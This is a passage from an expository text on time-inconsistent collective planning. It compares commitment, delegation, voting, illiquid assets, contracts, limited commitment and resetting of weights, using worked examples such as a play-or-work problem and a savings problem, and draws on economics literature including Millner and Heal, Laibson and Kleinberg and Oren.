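Principals might also prefer guaranteed minimum values to weights. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* shows that even then, the best plan settles into a fixed rule, although the planner may have to randomise first. Randomising adds at most as many extra actions as there are guarantees. For example, suppose the planner in the play-or-work problem maximises the patient principal's value while guaranteeing the impatient one 0.6. It plays at date 0, which gives the impatient principal 0.5. At date 1 it plays with a probability of 40%, which adds the other 0.1, and from date 2 it works forever.

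### The committed path in the savings problem

In the savings problem the planner can choose any amount of consumption, so the theorem for finite problems doesn't apply and the committed plan never quite becomes a fixed rule. Planned consumption at date t is D(t)/60 of the initial stock. As a share of the remaining stock, it falls from 1.67% a year at the start to 1.07% after 60 years and then approaches the 1% that the patient principal would choose alone. The table compares this path with the sophisticated planner's Markov equilibrium for an initial stock of 100.

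| Year | Patient principal's weight in the committed plan | Consumption, committed | Consumption, sophisticated | Stock left, committed | Stock left, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.67 | 1.67 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 92% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 47 | 37 |
| 100 | 98% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 31 | 19 |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 0.11 | 0.06 | 11 | 4 |

A self that went back to equal weights would want to consume one sixtieth of whatever was left. After ten years this is 13% more than the plan allows, after 60 years 56% more, and after a century 64% more. So whatever holds the plan in place must withstand more pressure as time passes.

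### Dividing the stock

If the principals consume separately, the planner can divide the stock between them at the first date and then withdraw. Millner and Heal show that this reproduces the committed plan exactly if each principal's share is proportional to their weight divided by their discount rate. In the savings problem, the patient principal gets five sixths of the stock and the impatient one gets one sixth. The patient principal consumes 1% of their holdings a year and the impatient one 5%, so each starts by consuming 0.83 a year from the initial stock of 100. Neither later wants to change their plan, because each discounts at a constant rate.

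Each principal is therefore time-consistent individually, and the planner can rely on that consistency. More generally, *Collective Investment Decision Making with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* derives the prices at which the members of a group, each deciding alone, would carry out an efficient plan for the whole group.

Property rights remove the stock from the planner's control, but they fail if the planner's later self can take it back. After 60 years, the patient principal has 45.7 left and the impatient one has 0.8. A planner that applied equal weights again would move 6.9 from the patient principal to the impatient one, who would then have more than nine times as much as before. Millner and Heal note that if the planner can redistribute at every date, the outcome is the same as without property rights.

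They also prove that this division of the stock is better than the Markov equilibrium when judged by equal weights at any date. A later self would therefore be glad that its predecessors had respected property rights, but would still gain by violating them. This division is also unavailable when the principals consume together. Nobody can own a private share of a stable climate, and two people in the same house can't heat it to different temperatures.

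### Handing the decision to a more patient planner

A planner that can't divide the stock can appoint someone else to manage it. Millner and Heal look for the best delegate among planners that also keep their weights constant. The best delegate's weights equal the property shares, five sixths for the patient principal and one sixth for the impatient one. The delegate is itself inconsistent and plans around its own later selves. It consumes 1.15% of the remaining stock each year, the constant share that every self of the original planner would like all of them to adopt. According to Millner and Heal, no planner with time-invariant preferences would choose a better plan, even one whose preferences are also time-consistent.

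The more the principals' discount rates differ, the more patient the delegate has to be. The original planner's rate exceeds the delegate's by a proportion equal to the variance of 1/r divided by the square of the mean of 1/r, where r is a principal's discount rate. In the savings problem, this is 1,600/3,600, or 44%.

Delegation removes the planner's control over current consumption only while the planner keeps delegating. At any date, a self could gain by briefly taking the decision back and consuming 1.67%, which is 44% above the permitted amount. This temptation stays constant, unlike the temptation to abandon the committed plan, which grows. A constant share is also cruder than the committed plan. If the principals consume separately, the delegate gives the impatient one only a sixth of each year's consumption, even at the start, when the committed plan would give that principal half.

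### Voting on consumption

The principals can also make the decision themselves. In Millner and Heal's voting model, they share a public good and decide by majority vote at every date how much of it to consume, and each voter correctly predicts later votes. The amount that the voter with the median discount rate would choose always wins, so the group follows that voter's consistent plan. The members don't have to commit to anything beyond the current vote. Jackson and Yariv found that a single vote on whole consumption paths can fail to produce a winner because each path loses to another, but voting on one number at a time avoids this.

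A majority always prefers the outcome to that of a planner that keeps its weights constant. Whether it is better by the planner's own objective depends on the median voter. Write α for the planner's discount rate divided by the median rate, and φ for the median rate divided by the best delegate's rate. Voting then gives a higher pooled value exactly when

ln α < φ(α − 1)

Voting is always an improvement if the median rate lies between the delegate's rate and the planner's. Suppose a third principal with a rate of 1.5% joins the two in the savings problem, with equal weights for all three. The planner would consume 1.61% of the stock a year, the best delegate 1.26% and the voters 1.5%, so voting would be an improvement. If the third principal's rate were 2%, the voters would consume 2%, the planner 1.76% and the delegate 1.32%, so voting would make things worse. With only the two original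 principals, every vote would be a tie.

Millner and Heal also give a simpler sufficient condition for planners that give impatient principals extra weight. The condition is that weights rise at least in proportion to the discount rate r and the average of 1/r is no higher than its median. They defend proportional weights as fair because impatient people get less value from the same constant consumption, and these weights equalize everyone's contribution to the total.

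Using these weights, they applied the model to a survey in which Moritz Drupp and colleagues asked economists what discount rate governments should use for public projects. The planner would consume 1.15% of the stock a year and the median voter 0.53%. Measured by pooled value, the planner falls short of the best delegate by 2.17 times as much as the median voter does.

Many of the economists recommended rates near zero, so the best delegate consumes only about a ten-millionth of the stock a year. That is so little that the ratio of 2.17 depends almost entirely on how much the others consume, and is simply 1.15 divided by 0.53. The result shows that the median economist in the survey is more patient than the average one. It is weak evidence of how voting would perform among citizens, and the benchmark is a plan under which the present generation consumes practically nothing.

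Voting removes the planner's discretion and fails if the median voter is too impatient or if the planner can overrule the vote.

### Assets that take time to sell

The devices so far transfer the decision to someone else. A planner can also keep the decision but delay its effect. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Laibson, 1997), a consumer can hold money in a liquid account or in an illiquid asset, such as a house or a pension. If the consumer decides to sell the asset or borrow against it, the cash arrives one period later. Each period's self therefore limits how much cash the next one has available.

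Laibson's consumer has the present-biased discounting that arises when one of two principals cares only about the present. That principal gains nothing from a sale whose proceeds arrive next period, so the decision to sell depends only on the other principal's preferences. The long-run capital stock in Laibson's model therefore does not depend on the strength of the present bias.

A short delay does less when both principals care about the future. Suppose that in the savings problem each self could decide only how much to release T years later. By then the weights it uses have drifted for T years, so it would release the share of the stock that the committed plan consumes at year T. That share is 1.67% with no notice, 1.64% with one year's notice and 1.47% with ten years' notice. Matching the best delegate's 1.15% takes about 40 years' notice.

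Illiquid assets also can't stop a self from spending its current income. In one of Laibson's examples, income alternates between good and bad years, and the consumer owns assets worth about three years' income. Earlier selves release extra cash for the bad years but can't withhold wages in the good ones, so consumption still rises or falls by about 0.4% for every 1% rise or fall in income.

Instant credit can undo the device altogether, because a self that can borrow against its house today no longer has to wait for the sale. Better financial markets could therefore make people worse off by giving them too much liquidity. Laibson suggests this loss of commitment may help explain why Americans saved less in the 1980s, when consumer credit was expanding fast. Only 16% of US families had a general credit card in 1970, and home equity credit lines were almost unknown before the mid-1980s. The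 timing fits, but Laibson also discusses another possible cause, a rise in the share of national income that reached consumers as cash.

### Contracts

A planner could instead sign a contract that obliges its next self to save. Laibson excludes such contracts from his model for two reasons. First, the next self and the other party could agree to cancel the contract, since the other party has nothing to lose. Second, US courts award compensation for losses but generally don't enforce penalties meant to deter a breach. A planner who fails to pay into their own savings account causes the other party no loss, so that party can't claim compensation.

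Both objections are weaker if the other party to the contract is a beneficiary of the plan. The patient principal loses when the planner overspends, so a court would have a loss to compensate, and the principal has no reason to cancel the contract for free.

However, the planner needs something to pay compensation with. In the play-or-work problem, a lapse at the second date leaves the patient principal 0.3 worse off, but the planner has already promised to work in every later period and has nothing more to offer. In the savings problem, it could pay only from the same stock. Such a contract therefore works only if a court can order the planner to carry out the plan, or if the planner has pledged something of value from outside the plan. The contract can also fail if nobody can prove a breach, particularly when it lets the planner spend more in an emergency and the planner claims there was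 one.

### The price of rigidity

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study this last problem in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*. A person expects to learn something later about how much they need to spend, so they have a reason to keep options open, but they also expect to be tempted to spend too much. Only the later self sees how great the need is, and it would exaggerate if a rule allowed more spending in emergencies. The person therefore has to choose in advance which combinations of spending and saving to leave available.

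In one version, the principals have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3. The planner sets a rule today for its next self, which will divide a stock between its own period and the one after. Both principals benefit from all the consumption and have logarithmic utility. Since D(1) is 0.6 and D(2) is 0.45, today's planner values the later period at 75% of the earlier one, but the next self will reset the weights and value it at 60%. The value of spending in the earlier period is also multiplied by a need θ, drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5. The last column gives the average loss to today's planner as a share of the stock.

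| Rule for the next self | Saved if θ = 0.5 | Saved if θ = 1 | Saved if θ = 1.5 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What today's planner would choose if it saw θ | 60% | 42.9% | 33.3% | 0 |
| No restriction | 54.5% | 37.5% | 28.6% | 0.59% |
| Always save the same amount | 42.9% | 42.9% | 42.9% | 1.07% |
| Save at least 37.5% | 54.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.35% |

A completely rigid plan is worse here than no commitment at all. The best minimum saving level removes about 40% of the loss that an unrestricted self would cause. It leaves the next self free when the need is low and binds when the need is above 1. Rigidity does less harm when the planner expects to learn less. If θ varied only between 0.8 and 1.2, the best minimum would be 42.9% and would always bind, just like the rigid plan.

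Amador and colleagues found that the best rule always includes a minimum level of saving. Below some level, any amount of saving is too little even for the people with the greatest need, so ruling out the lowest amounts does no harm. Under a condition on how likely different levels of need are, the best rule consists only of this minimum. They suggest that the same analysis applies to a paternalistic government and to laws that require a minimum amount of schooling.

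Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two of these results. They showed that the best rule can include "money burning", letting a self spend more only if it also wastes some of the stock. The best rule can require this when there are only two possible levels of need, and even when need varies continuously, it can require it of the selves with the greatest need. A penalty for withdrawing retirement savings early works similarly from the saver's point of view, because it allows spending but makes it expensive. Halac and Yared extend the analysis to governments that are biased towards spending and face economic shocks lasting more than one period. They note that no fiscal constitution can prescribe a policy for every contingency.

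All these rules restrict a self that is expected to use the original weights. Storing Pitis's running factors changes the weights instead. In the example, if the next self gave the patient principal 75% of the weight, it would value the later period at 75% of the earlier one, as today's planner does. It could see θ, choose freely and save exactly the amounts in the first row of the table. It would have no reason to exaggerate the need or restore the original weights, so the arrangement would fail only if someone else restored them.

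## Who would want to undo the commitment, and should they be able to?

A planner that stores its drifting weights keeps to its plan until someone resets them to their original values. Its principals will never all agree to a reset, because the planner could have included from the start any later change that benefited some of them and harmed none.

### Unanimous consent

Suppose that the planner has reached date s, and that c is the rest of its plan. Someone proposes another continuation, c′, with Vᵢ(c′) ≥ Vᵢ(c) for every principal i and a strict inequality for at least one. Seen from date 0, replacing c with c′ leaves everything before date s as it was and changes principal i's value by

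δᵢˢ[Vᵢ(c′) − Vᵢ(c)]

This is never negative, and it is positive for at least one principal. The planner could therefore have written c′ into the plan at date 0, making at least one principal better off and none worse off. But the committed plan maximizes a positively weighted sum of the principals' values, so it is Pareto efficient, and no such c′ exists.

The discount factors shrink gains and losses at different speeds, but they never turn a gain into a loss. A planner that adds up values can reverse its plan because the relative sizes change, whereas unanimity depends only on the signs. In the play-or-work problem, the impatient principal would gain 0.5 from one more period of play at the second date, and the patient one would lose 0.3. The sum is positive, but the patient principal would refuse.

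The proof also covers compensation. If both principals would gain from the impatient one paying the patient one for the extra period of play, an efficient plan would already include that payment. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall use the same reasoning for agreements under uncertainty in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (2002): whatever has happened so far, the rest of an efficient agreement must itself be efficient. This holds only if the agreement provides for every event. If something happens that the plan didn't cover, or if the principals' preferences change, they may all want to amend it.

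Requiring unanimity to change a plan also protects bad plans, as long as they are efficient. The patient principal gets nothing from a plan of playing forever, but can't get it changed by agreement because the impatient principal would veto any change.

Both principals in the savings problem would agree to replace the sophisticated plan, because it is inefficient. Suppose they switched to a committed plan that gives the patient principal 30% of the initial weight and the impatient one 70%. The switch would be worth the same to the patient principal as 8.7% more consumption at every date, and to the impatient one as 2.7% more. Afterwards, they would never both vote to leave the new plan.

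### Who would object

Most obviously, a planner that goes back to equal weights would want to undo the committed plan. In the play-or-work problem, it would want to play again, but only one of the two principals would want that too.

A majority of the principals could also overturn the plan. Suppose the one-off task has one principal with a discount factor of 0.9 and two with 0.3, all with equal weight. Doing the job at once is worth 0.25 on average, compared with 0.325 next period and 0.3225 the period after that, so the committed planner schedules it for date 1. At date 1, the two impatient principals would vote to postpone it, since a period's delay cuts each one's loss from 0.25 to 0.075. They would vote the same way at every later date, so the planner would never do the job.

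A patient majority is less of a threat to the commitment, because the plan moves towards what that majority wants. Impatient principals have more reason to object as time passes.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when someone uses it. If the plan continues unless everyone agrees to change it, a veto protects the plan. But if the planner needs everyone's approval for each period's action, an impatient principal can withhold approval for work until the others agree to some play. A principal who can leave has similar power, even without a formal veto.

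The proof covers only people whose values the planner counted at the start. Those who become principals later may find that the plan already in force gives their wishes no weight.

### Bargaining again at every date

Suppose the principals meet at each date and negotiate what the planner should do. Whether this undoes the plan depends on what happens if they fail to agree. If the old plan then stays in force, each principal will accept only a change that leaves them no worse off, and by the proof no such change is worth making. If the old plan lapses, they negotiate afresh, and with the same bargaining strengths as before they settle on the same fixed weights that cause the inconsistency.

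The kind of planner they resemble then depends on what they expect of later meetings. If they believe each agreement is final, they act like a naive planner, and in the one-off task they agree at every meeting to do the job next period. If they foresee the later meetings, they act like a sophisticated planner, and with a last date of 10 they do the job at once.

Economists who study couples call this repeated bargaining "no commitment". In *Commitment and the Dynamics of Household Labor Supply*, Theloudis, Velilla and colleagues (2023) solve a two-period version backwards from the last period, so their couple is sophisticated. Neither partner's first-period earnings affect how the couple divides the second period's income.

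### Agreements that last while nobody wants to leave

Limited commitment lies between full commitment and none. People keep to an agreement until one of them would do better by leaving. Ligon and colleagues analyse two village households that promise to help each other in bad years, with no court to enforce the promise. A household that breaks it loses all future help and may also face social penalties.

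In the best such agreement, the ratio of the two households' weights changes only when one household would otherwise leave. For each combination of incomes, there is a range of ratios at which both households would rather stay. If the last period's ratio lies within that range, the households keep it. If it lies outside, they move it to the nearest end of the range, which is the smallest change that stops the dissatisfied household from leaving.

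A couple with logarithmic utility and a joint income of 100 in each of two periods shows how the three regimes differ. They start with equal weights, so each would consume 50. In the first period only, one partner can leave for an option as good as consuming 60 in both periods.

- With full commitment, both partners go on consuming 50.
- With limited commitment, that partner's weight rises from 1 to 1.5, giving a division of 60 to 40 in both periods.
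- With no commitment, the division shifts in that partner's favour in the first period, and in the second it depends only on the partners' positions at that time.

If the chance had been worth only 45 a period, it would have changed nothing under limited commitment, but it could still have improved that partner's bargaining position under no commitment.

Mazzocco (2007), in *Household Intertemporal Behaviour*, developed a test of whether couples commit fully, and the data rejected full commitment. Theloudis and colleagues point out that this result can't distinguish limited commitment from no commitment. Their test also includes past events, because old wage changes have a lasting effect on bargaining power only under limited commitment. In two decades of data on married couples in the United States, a rise in one partner's wage was followed by less work for that partner and more for the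 other, and rises from several periods earlier still had this effect. For the sample as a whole, the data reject both full commitment and no commitment, although many individual couples behave as if fully committed.

Ligon and colleagues likewise found that a limited-commitment model explained consumption in three Indian villages better than a full risk-sharing model did. It accounted for how consumption responded to income, but richer households consumed less than it predicted.

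Neither result directly tests what couples do when they differ in patience. *Consume now or later?*, the 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, comes closer. Its model allows for limited differences in patience between the members of a household, and could explain the choices of 98.4% of the sample. But the study followed each household for only a short time, which makes a flexible model easy to fit.

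Limited commitment also changes how a group can punish someone who breaks an agreement. When the selves of one planner threaten each other, they are tempted to forgive a lapse and start again. Ligon and colleagues explain that two households can avoid this by moving to the efficient agreement that is worst for the offender and best for the other household, which then has no reason to renegotiate.

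### When an impatient principal can leave

Ligon and colleagues assume that both households have the same discount factor, so their weights stay constant between renegotiations. Alcalá shows that if the discount factors differ, an efficient plan gradually shifts weight towards the more patient principal. The impatient principal therefore gets less and less from staying in the plan.

Suppose that in the play-or-work problem, the impatient principal can leave at any date after the first for something worth 0.2 to them, and that the planner can't operate without both principals. The committed plan gives the impatient principal nothing after the first period, so they would leave. The best plan that keeps them is to play for the whole first period and for 20% of every later one. The impatient principal's weight relative to the patient one's falls from 1 to 0.56 after the first period, and the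 threat of leaving raises it to 0.6, where play and work are equally valuable. At every later date, it falls to 0.33 and rises to 0.6 again.

| Plan | Impatient principal | Patient principal | Pooled value at the first date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can leave | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| The impatient principal can leave for 0.2 | 0.60 | 2.16 | 2.76 |
| The impatient principal gives up the right to leave in return for the same 0.60 | 0.60 | 2.59 | 3.19 |

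The impatient principal gains 0.10 from the right to leave, while the patient one loses 0.54. The right is so inefficient because the planner has to keep providing play at dates that the impatient principal hardly cares about at the start. Both could do better if the impatient principal gave up the right in exchange for more play early on. The last row shows such an exchange, in which the planner plays for 40% of the second period and then works forever.

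There can still be good reasons to let people leave. Theloudis and colleagues note that limits to commitment also protect partners from economic abuse and offer a way out of a bad marriage. A principal who has signed away the right to leave depends on the planner continuing to treat them as agreed.

### Members who can't bind each other

A group can fail to keep to its plan even if all its members are equally patient. *Time-Consistent Individuals, Time-Inconsistent Households* (Hertzberg, 2026) models a couple who share their wealth and have the same constant discount factor. Each partner decides alone how much to spend on private consumption and on goods they share, such as housing. They care about each other, but each cares more about their own consumption. Each gives their own consumption a weight of (1 + ∆)/2 and the other's (1 − ∆)/2, where ∆ measures selfishness from 0 to 1.

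A partner who spends a dollar on themselves enjoys all of it, but a dollar saved later pays for both partners' consumption. With logarithmic utility, saving therefore earns each partner a private return of R/(1 + ∆), where R is the return to the household. Both spend too much early on, even though they agree on how fast the household should spend its wealth. In an example with 50 periods, a discount factor of 0.95 and ∆ = 0.4, they spend 22% more than the best plan in the first year and less than 51% of the planned amount in each of the last five. They would give up 3.54% of their initial wealth to be able to commit to that plan.

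Separate bank accounts only partly help. Each partner knows that the other may later send them money or pay for the shared goods, and that saving more now would reduce these contributions. In one of Hertzberg's three-period examples, the value of commitment with separate accounts is still at least about 85% of its original level.

A better remedy is to require both partners' signatures for withdrawals. A 1984 US law did this for many retirement accounts, and Hertzberg cites a study by Saku Aura that found the law increased saving. Joint approval works because neither partner wants the other to overspend. It would also stop an impatient principal from raiding a pooled fund alone, but it would not stop a planner that controls the fund and changes its own weights. Hertzberg warns that joint approval may prevent partners from responding to needs that only one of them can observe.

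### The twins and the oil field

Whether anyone should have the power to reset the weights is a moral question, and Millner and Heal use two stories to show that the answer may depend on who is affected. In the first, identical twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday from a cousin they never met. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner gives each twin half and leaves.

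If the fortune was 100 and Ada and Bertha have discount rates of 5% and 1%, Ada has 30.3 left and Bertha has 45.2 when the planner returns ten years later. A planner that always applies the same weights ignores the past and treats the twins as having equal claims, so it takes 7.5 from Bertha and gives it to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair. Ada has already enjoyed the money she spent, and Bertha would lose money because she saved it. They suggest this reaction could be justified because people still benefit from memories of past consumption, or because the day of the inheritance is the right date from which to count what each twin has received.

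In the second story, a nation discovers enough oil to last for generations. Half of each generation is "Avaricious" and discounts the welfare of later generations heavily, while the other half is "Benevolent" and does not. A planner that kept to the founding generation's plan would soon give nearly all the weight to the Benevolent. If the two groups discounted at 5% and 1% a year, the Avaricious would have 8% of the weight after 60 years and 2% after a century, although they would still be half of the population. The planner would act as if living citizens benefited from what their dead ancestors had consumed.

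The important difference is whether those who lose influence have had something in return. Ada's weight shrinks because she has already had more than Bertha. An Avaricious citizen born a century after the discovery has had nothing in return, because the early consumption that used up their influence went to other people. Millner and Heal (2015) therefore thought resetting the weights might be right between generations, though not within one.

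By 2016, Millner and Heal were more cautious and defended resetting only as a description of how successive generations are likely to behave. They also described an ethical alternative, a planner that adds up everyone's lifetime welfare, whenever they are born. This planner is time-consistent and doesn't ignore later generations, but it requires living citizens to set aside their own opinions about how much those generations matter.

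Resetting doesn't give unborn citizens a say either. Each generation that returns to equal weights extracts more oil than its predecessors intended, leaving less for them. In their earlier paper, Millner and Heal conceded that resetting also ignores the wishes of the dead, whose restraint left the living with the oil. They show that a planner can follow a consistent plan within each generation and reset between generations.

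### Commitments that expire or fade

Pitis also objects to binding later generations, because people's preferences change and the living shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences. Giving each generation's preferences some weight doesn't satisfy everyone if there are infinitely many generations and their values are bounded. The weights of distant generations must then become so small that a finite number of early generations decides everything.

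He therefore proposes two compromises. With N-step commitment, the planner follows the committed plan for N periods and then resets its weights. In the play-or-work problem, it plays once every N periods, like a naive planner that reviews its plan only that often. If N is 30, the plan is worth 3.19 at the first date, almost as much as permanent commitment. The loss falls on the patient principal, who gets 2.54 instead of 2.70 if N is 10, while the impatient principal still gets 0.50.

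The other compromise, which Pitis calls historical discounting, lets the influence of past weights fade gradually. The planner keeps a running factor yᵢ for each principal, as in the committed plan, but updates it to

η × yᵢδᵢ/γ + (1 − η) × wᵢ

where wᵢ is the principal's original weight and η is a number between 0 and 1. With η = 1 the planner is fully committed, and with η = 0 it resets at every date.

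In the play-or-work problem, suppose γ is 0.9, so the patient principal's factor stays at 1. The planner plays as long as the impatient principal's factor is above 0.6. If η is above 0.9, the factor falls below 0.6 after one period, and the planner plays once and then works forever, as it would under full commitment. If η is between 0.6 and 0.9, it plays for longer before working, and if η is below 0.6, it never stops playing. Even with η = 0.95, the impatient principal's factor never falls below about 0.11, so this principal keeps a small influence that could matter if their stake increased later.

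Pitis tests the method on a variant in which preferences actually change. Over the first ten periods, a taste for occasional play replaces the ordinary taste for play. The new taste has a discount factor of 0.9 and is satisfied by playing once every ten periods. The last column shows each plan's value under the preferences held at the first date.

| η | What the planner does | Value at the first date |
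|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Plays for 5 periods, then every 10 periods | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Plays for 3 periods, then every 10 periods | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Plays once, works for 14 periods, then plays every 10 periods | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 periods, then plays every 10 periods | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 periods, then plays every 10 periods | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

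Full commitment necessarily scores highest in this table because the values use only the first date's preferences. By the preferences that hold from the tenth period on, each occasional period of play is worth 0.5 and the work it replaces only 0.3, so a planner that works forever misses a gain of 0.2 each time. With η = 0.98, the planner switches to work with occasional play after 50 periods of work, and the loss by the first date's preferences is only 0.002. With η = 0.90, it switches after 14 periods, and the loss is 0.095.

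## How much value does each kind of planner lose?

Pitis's test judged every plan by the first date's preferences. One could also judge a planner's loss by the preferences of all its selves, or of each principal separately, and the answers can differ. Suppose a planner that would have played forever in the play-or-work problem adopts the committed plan instead. The first self's value rises from 1.00 to 3.20, and every later self's value rises from 1.00 to 3.00, but the impatient principal's value at the first date falls from 1.00 to 0.50.

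### Choosing a judge

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, faced this problem with a single present-biased person. They thought that requiring an improvement to leave no self worse off was too strict, because one self could then block a change that nearly all the others strongly prefer. Instead, they judged changes from the view of an imaginary earlier self that has no decision to make and weights all later periods equally.

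Judging a plan from one period earlier removes a present-biased person's bias, but it shifts a pooled planner towards the more patient principal, because it multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor. With factors of 0.9 and 0.3 and equal starting weights, the patient principal would get 75% of the weight one period before the start and 99% four periods before it, so the long view is close to the patient principal's own view.

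Combining the judgements of all the selves requires a further ranking, which Millner and Heal call a "meta preference". They prove that if this ranking follows the selves whenever they all agree, and no single self dictates it, a time-consistent planner would never choose the top-ranked plan. The committed plan is best for the first self, but some other plan is a better compromise among all the selves.

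### The three problems compared

The table uses the first self's judgement. For the savings problem, it shows how much more the naive planner would have to consume at every date to do as well.

| Planner | Play-or-work | One-off task | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 3.20 | 0.525 | 9.4% |
| Sophisticated, with selves that discipline one another | 3.00 | 0.5 | 8.0% |
| Sophisticated, Markov | 1.00 | 0.5 or 0.525 | 0 |
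| Naive | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The 3.00 figure holds only if the planner can divide its time within a period. The 8.0% figure assumes that every self keeps to the best constant share of the stock, which is 1.15% a year. The Markov planner's result in the one-off task depends on where the last date falls.

Foresight recovers nearly all the value of the one-off task and none in the other two problems, because it helps only when today's action changes what later selves do. If today's self does the task, later selves can't postpone it. In the other two problems, later selves still play even if today's self works, and still consume the same share of the stock even if today's self saves more, unless they respond to what earlier selves did.

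### What commitment is worth in the savings problem

The committed planner consumes D(t)/60 of the initial stock per year at time t. The naive and sophisticated planners both consume e^(−t/60)/60. With logarithmic value, the committed planner's advantage at time t is therefore

L(t) = ln D(t) + t/60

To express this as a percentage, suppose that consumption rose by a proportion g at every date. That would add ln(1 + g) at every moment, which is worth ln(1 + g)/r to a principal with discount rate r. The committed plan is worth the same to that principal as the rise if

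ln(1 + g) = r ∫ e^(−rt) L(t) dt

The right-hand side is an average of L(t) that gives less weight to later dates. Since D(t) = ½e^(−0.01t)(1 + e^(−0.04t)), we can split L(t) into three parts and average each one. The average delay is 1/r, or 100 years for the patient principal and 20 for the impatient one.

| Part of L(t) | Patient principal | Impatient principal |
|---|---|---|
| −ln 2 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
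| t/60 − 0.01t | 0.667 | 0.133 |
| ln(1 + e^(−0.04t)) | 0.161 | 0.425 |
| Total, ln(1 + g) | 0.135 | −0.135 |
| Change in consumption, g | +14.4% | −12.6% |

We calculate the pooled gain from the principals' gains in value, not their percentage gains. The patient principal gains 0.135/0.01 = 13.5, and the impatient one gains −0.135/0.05 = −2.7. With equal weights, the pooled gain is 5.4. One unit of value at every moment is worth 60 to the pool, so ln(1 + g) = 5.4/60 = 0.09. Commitment is therefore worth as much to the pool as a permanent increase in consumption of about 9.4%.

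The impatient principal loses because the committed plan provides less consumption for about a century, and they hardly care about what comes after that. The best constant share is even worse for them. It starts at 1.15% instead of 1.67%, which hurts them as much as a 23% cut in consumption, while the patient principal gains 16%.

Later selves gain more from commitment than the first one, because they inherit a larger stock. For the self at year 60, using equal weights, being on the committed path instead of the naive one is worth 36% more consumption from then on. That self would still like to abandon the plan and consume faster. All the selves therefore prefer that the planner had committed in the past, although one of the two principals loses from commitment at the start.

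If the principals consume separately, commitment matters much more, because it also changes how the planner divides each year's consumption. Both principals start with the same consumption under either plan. Each one's consumption then falls at their own discount rate r with commitment, and at 1/60 a year without it. The proportional gain g from commitment satisfies ln(1 + g) = 1/(60r) − 1, which is two thirds for the patient principal and minus two thirds for the impatient one. Commitment is equivalent to 95% more consumption for the patient principal, 49% less for the impatient one and 56% more for the pool.

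### How bad can it get?

Three examples can't show how large the losses might be in other problems. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, looked for the worst case among all tasks of a certain kind. They represent a task as a graph in which points are stages of progress and arrows are steps that take effort. The planner must get from a start to a goal and can never return to an earlier stage. It is present-biased, so it multiplies the effort of the next step by b, a number above 1, but does not otherwise discount.

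A single person might have such preferences. A pool of two principals also has them if both bear the same costs, one cares only about the present, and the other doesn't discount at all. Then b is 1 divided by the weight share of the principal who doesn't discount, so equal weights give b = 2.

Their worst case builds on a story by the economist George Akerlof, who kept resolving to post a parcel the next day. Suppose that finishing the task takes 1 unit of effort today and that the effort required grows by 90% with each period of delay. If b is 2, finishing now feels like 2 units and finishing next period feels like 1.9, so a naive planner waits. It makes the same comparison every period, and if it has to finish after ten periods, the task takes 613 units of effort instead of 1.

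The cost ratio, which is the planner's cost divided by the lowest possible cost, can therefore grow exponentially with the number of stages. Kleinberg and Oren prove that any task with an exponential cost ratio must contain a large copy of Akerlof's structure, a long chain of stages with a way to the goal from each. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) confirms that this structure is the worst case by finding a tight upper limit for graphs without it. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) lets the bias vary randomly from step to step, and finds conditions under which the worst ratio is still exponential and others under which it stays constant however long the task is.

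Foresight removes the exponential losses. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, prove that a sophisticated planner's cost is never more than b times the lowest possible cost, however large the graph. A planner that underestimates its bias can still do as badly as a naive one, but if it overestimates its bias as b′, its cost is at most b′ times the lowest.

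These theorems assume present bias, but similar limits hold for any pool of exponential discounters who bear the same costs. Let the most patient principal have discount factor δ₁ and a share w₁ of the weight. A sophisticated self does at least as well as it would by taking any other step, at cost c, and leaving the rest to its successors. No principal discounts the successors' costs by less than δ₁ does, so

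pooled cost from here ≤ c + δ₁ × pooled cost from the next stage

Applying this along the patient principal's lowest-cost route shows that the sophisticated planner's pooled cost is at most what that route costs the patient principal. Any plan's pooled cost is at least w₁ times its cost to the patient principal. The sophisticated planner's pooled cost is therefore at most 1/w₁ times the committed planner's, or at most twice as high when the weights are equal.

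A naive planner's exponential losses also occur with a pooled objective. The planner keeps waiting if the cost grows by a factor below 1/D(1) each period. If that factor is also above 1/δ₁, the discounted cost grows without limit. Some growth rates always meet both conditions, because the patient principal discounts less than the average. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3, these rates lie between 11% and 67% per period.

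### When foresight does harm

The ranking of the two planners can reverse when the immediate consequence is a reward. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate this with a cinema that shows films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 on four successive Saturdays. The viewer counts everything after the present at half its value.

- If they must miss one film to write a report, someone without the bias would miss the first film. A sophisticated person misses the second, and a naive one keeps postponing the report and misses the last and best.
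- If they have a coupon for only one film, someone without the bias would wait for the last. A naive person waits until the third Saturday before giving in, but a sophisticated person sees the first and worst.

The sophisticated person knows that on the third Saturday they would not wait for the fourth. On the second Saturday, they would expect to see the third film at best, so they would settle for the second. Knowing this, they go on the first. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that even a tiny bias can cause large losses in this way. Only sophisticated people are at risk when rewards are immediate, and only naive people are when costs are immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that a little uncertainty about one's own bias might stop the unravelling, but say that case still needs to be worked out.

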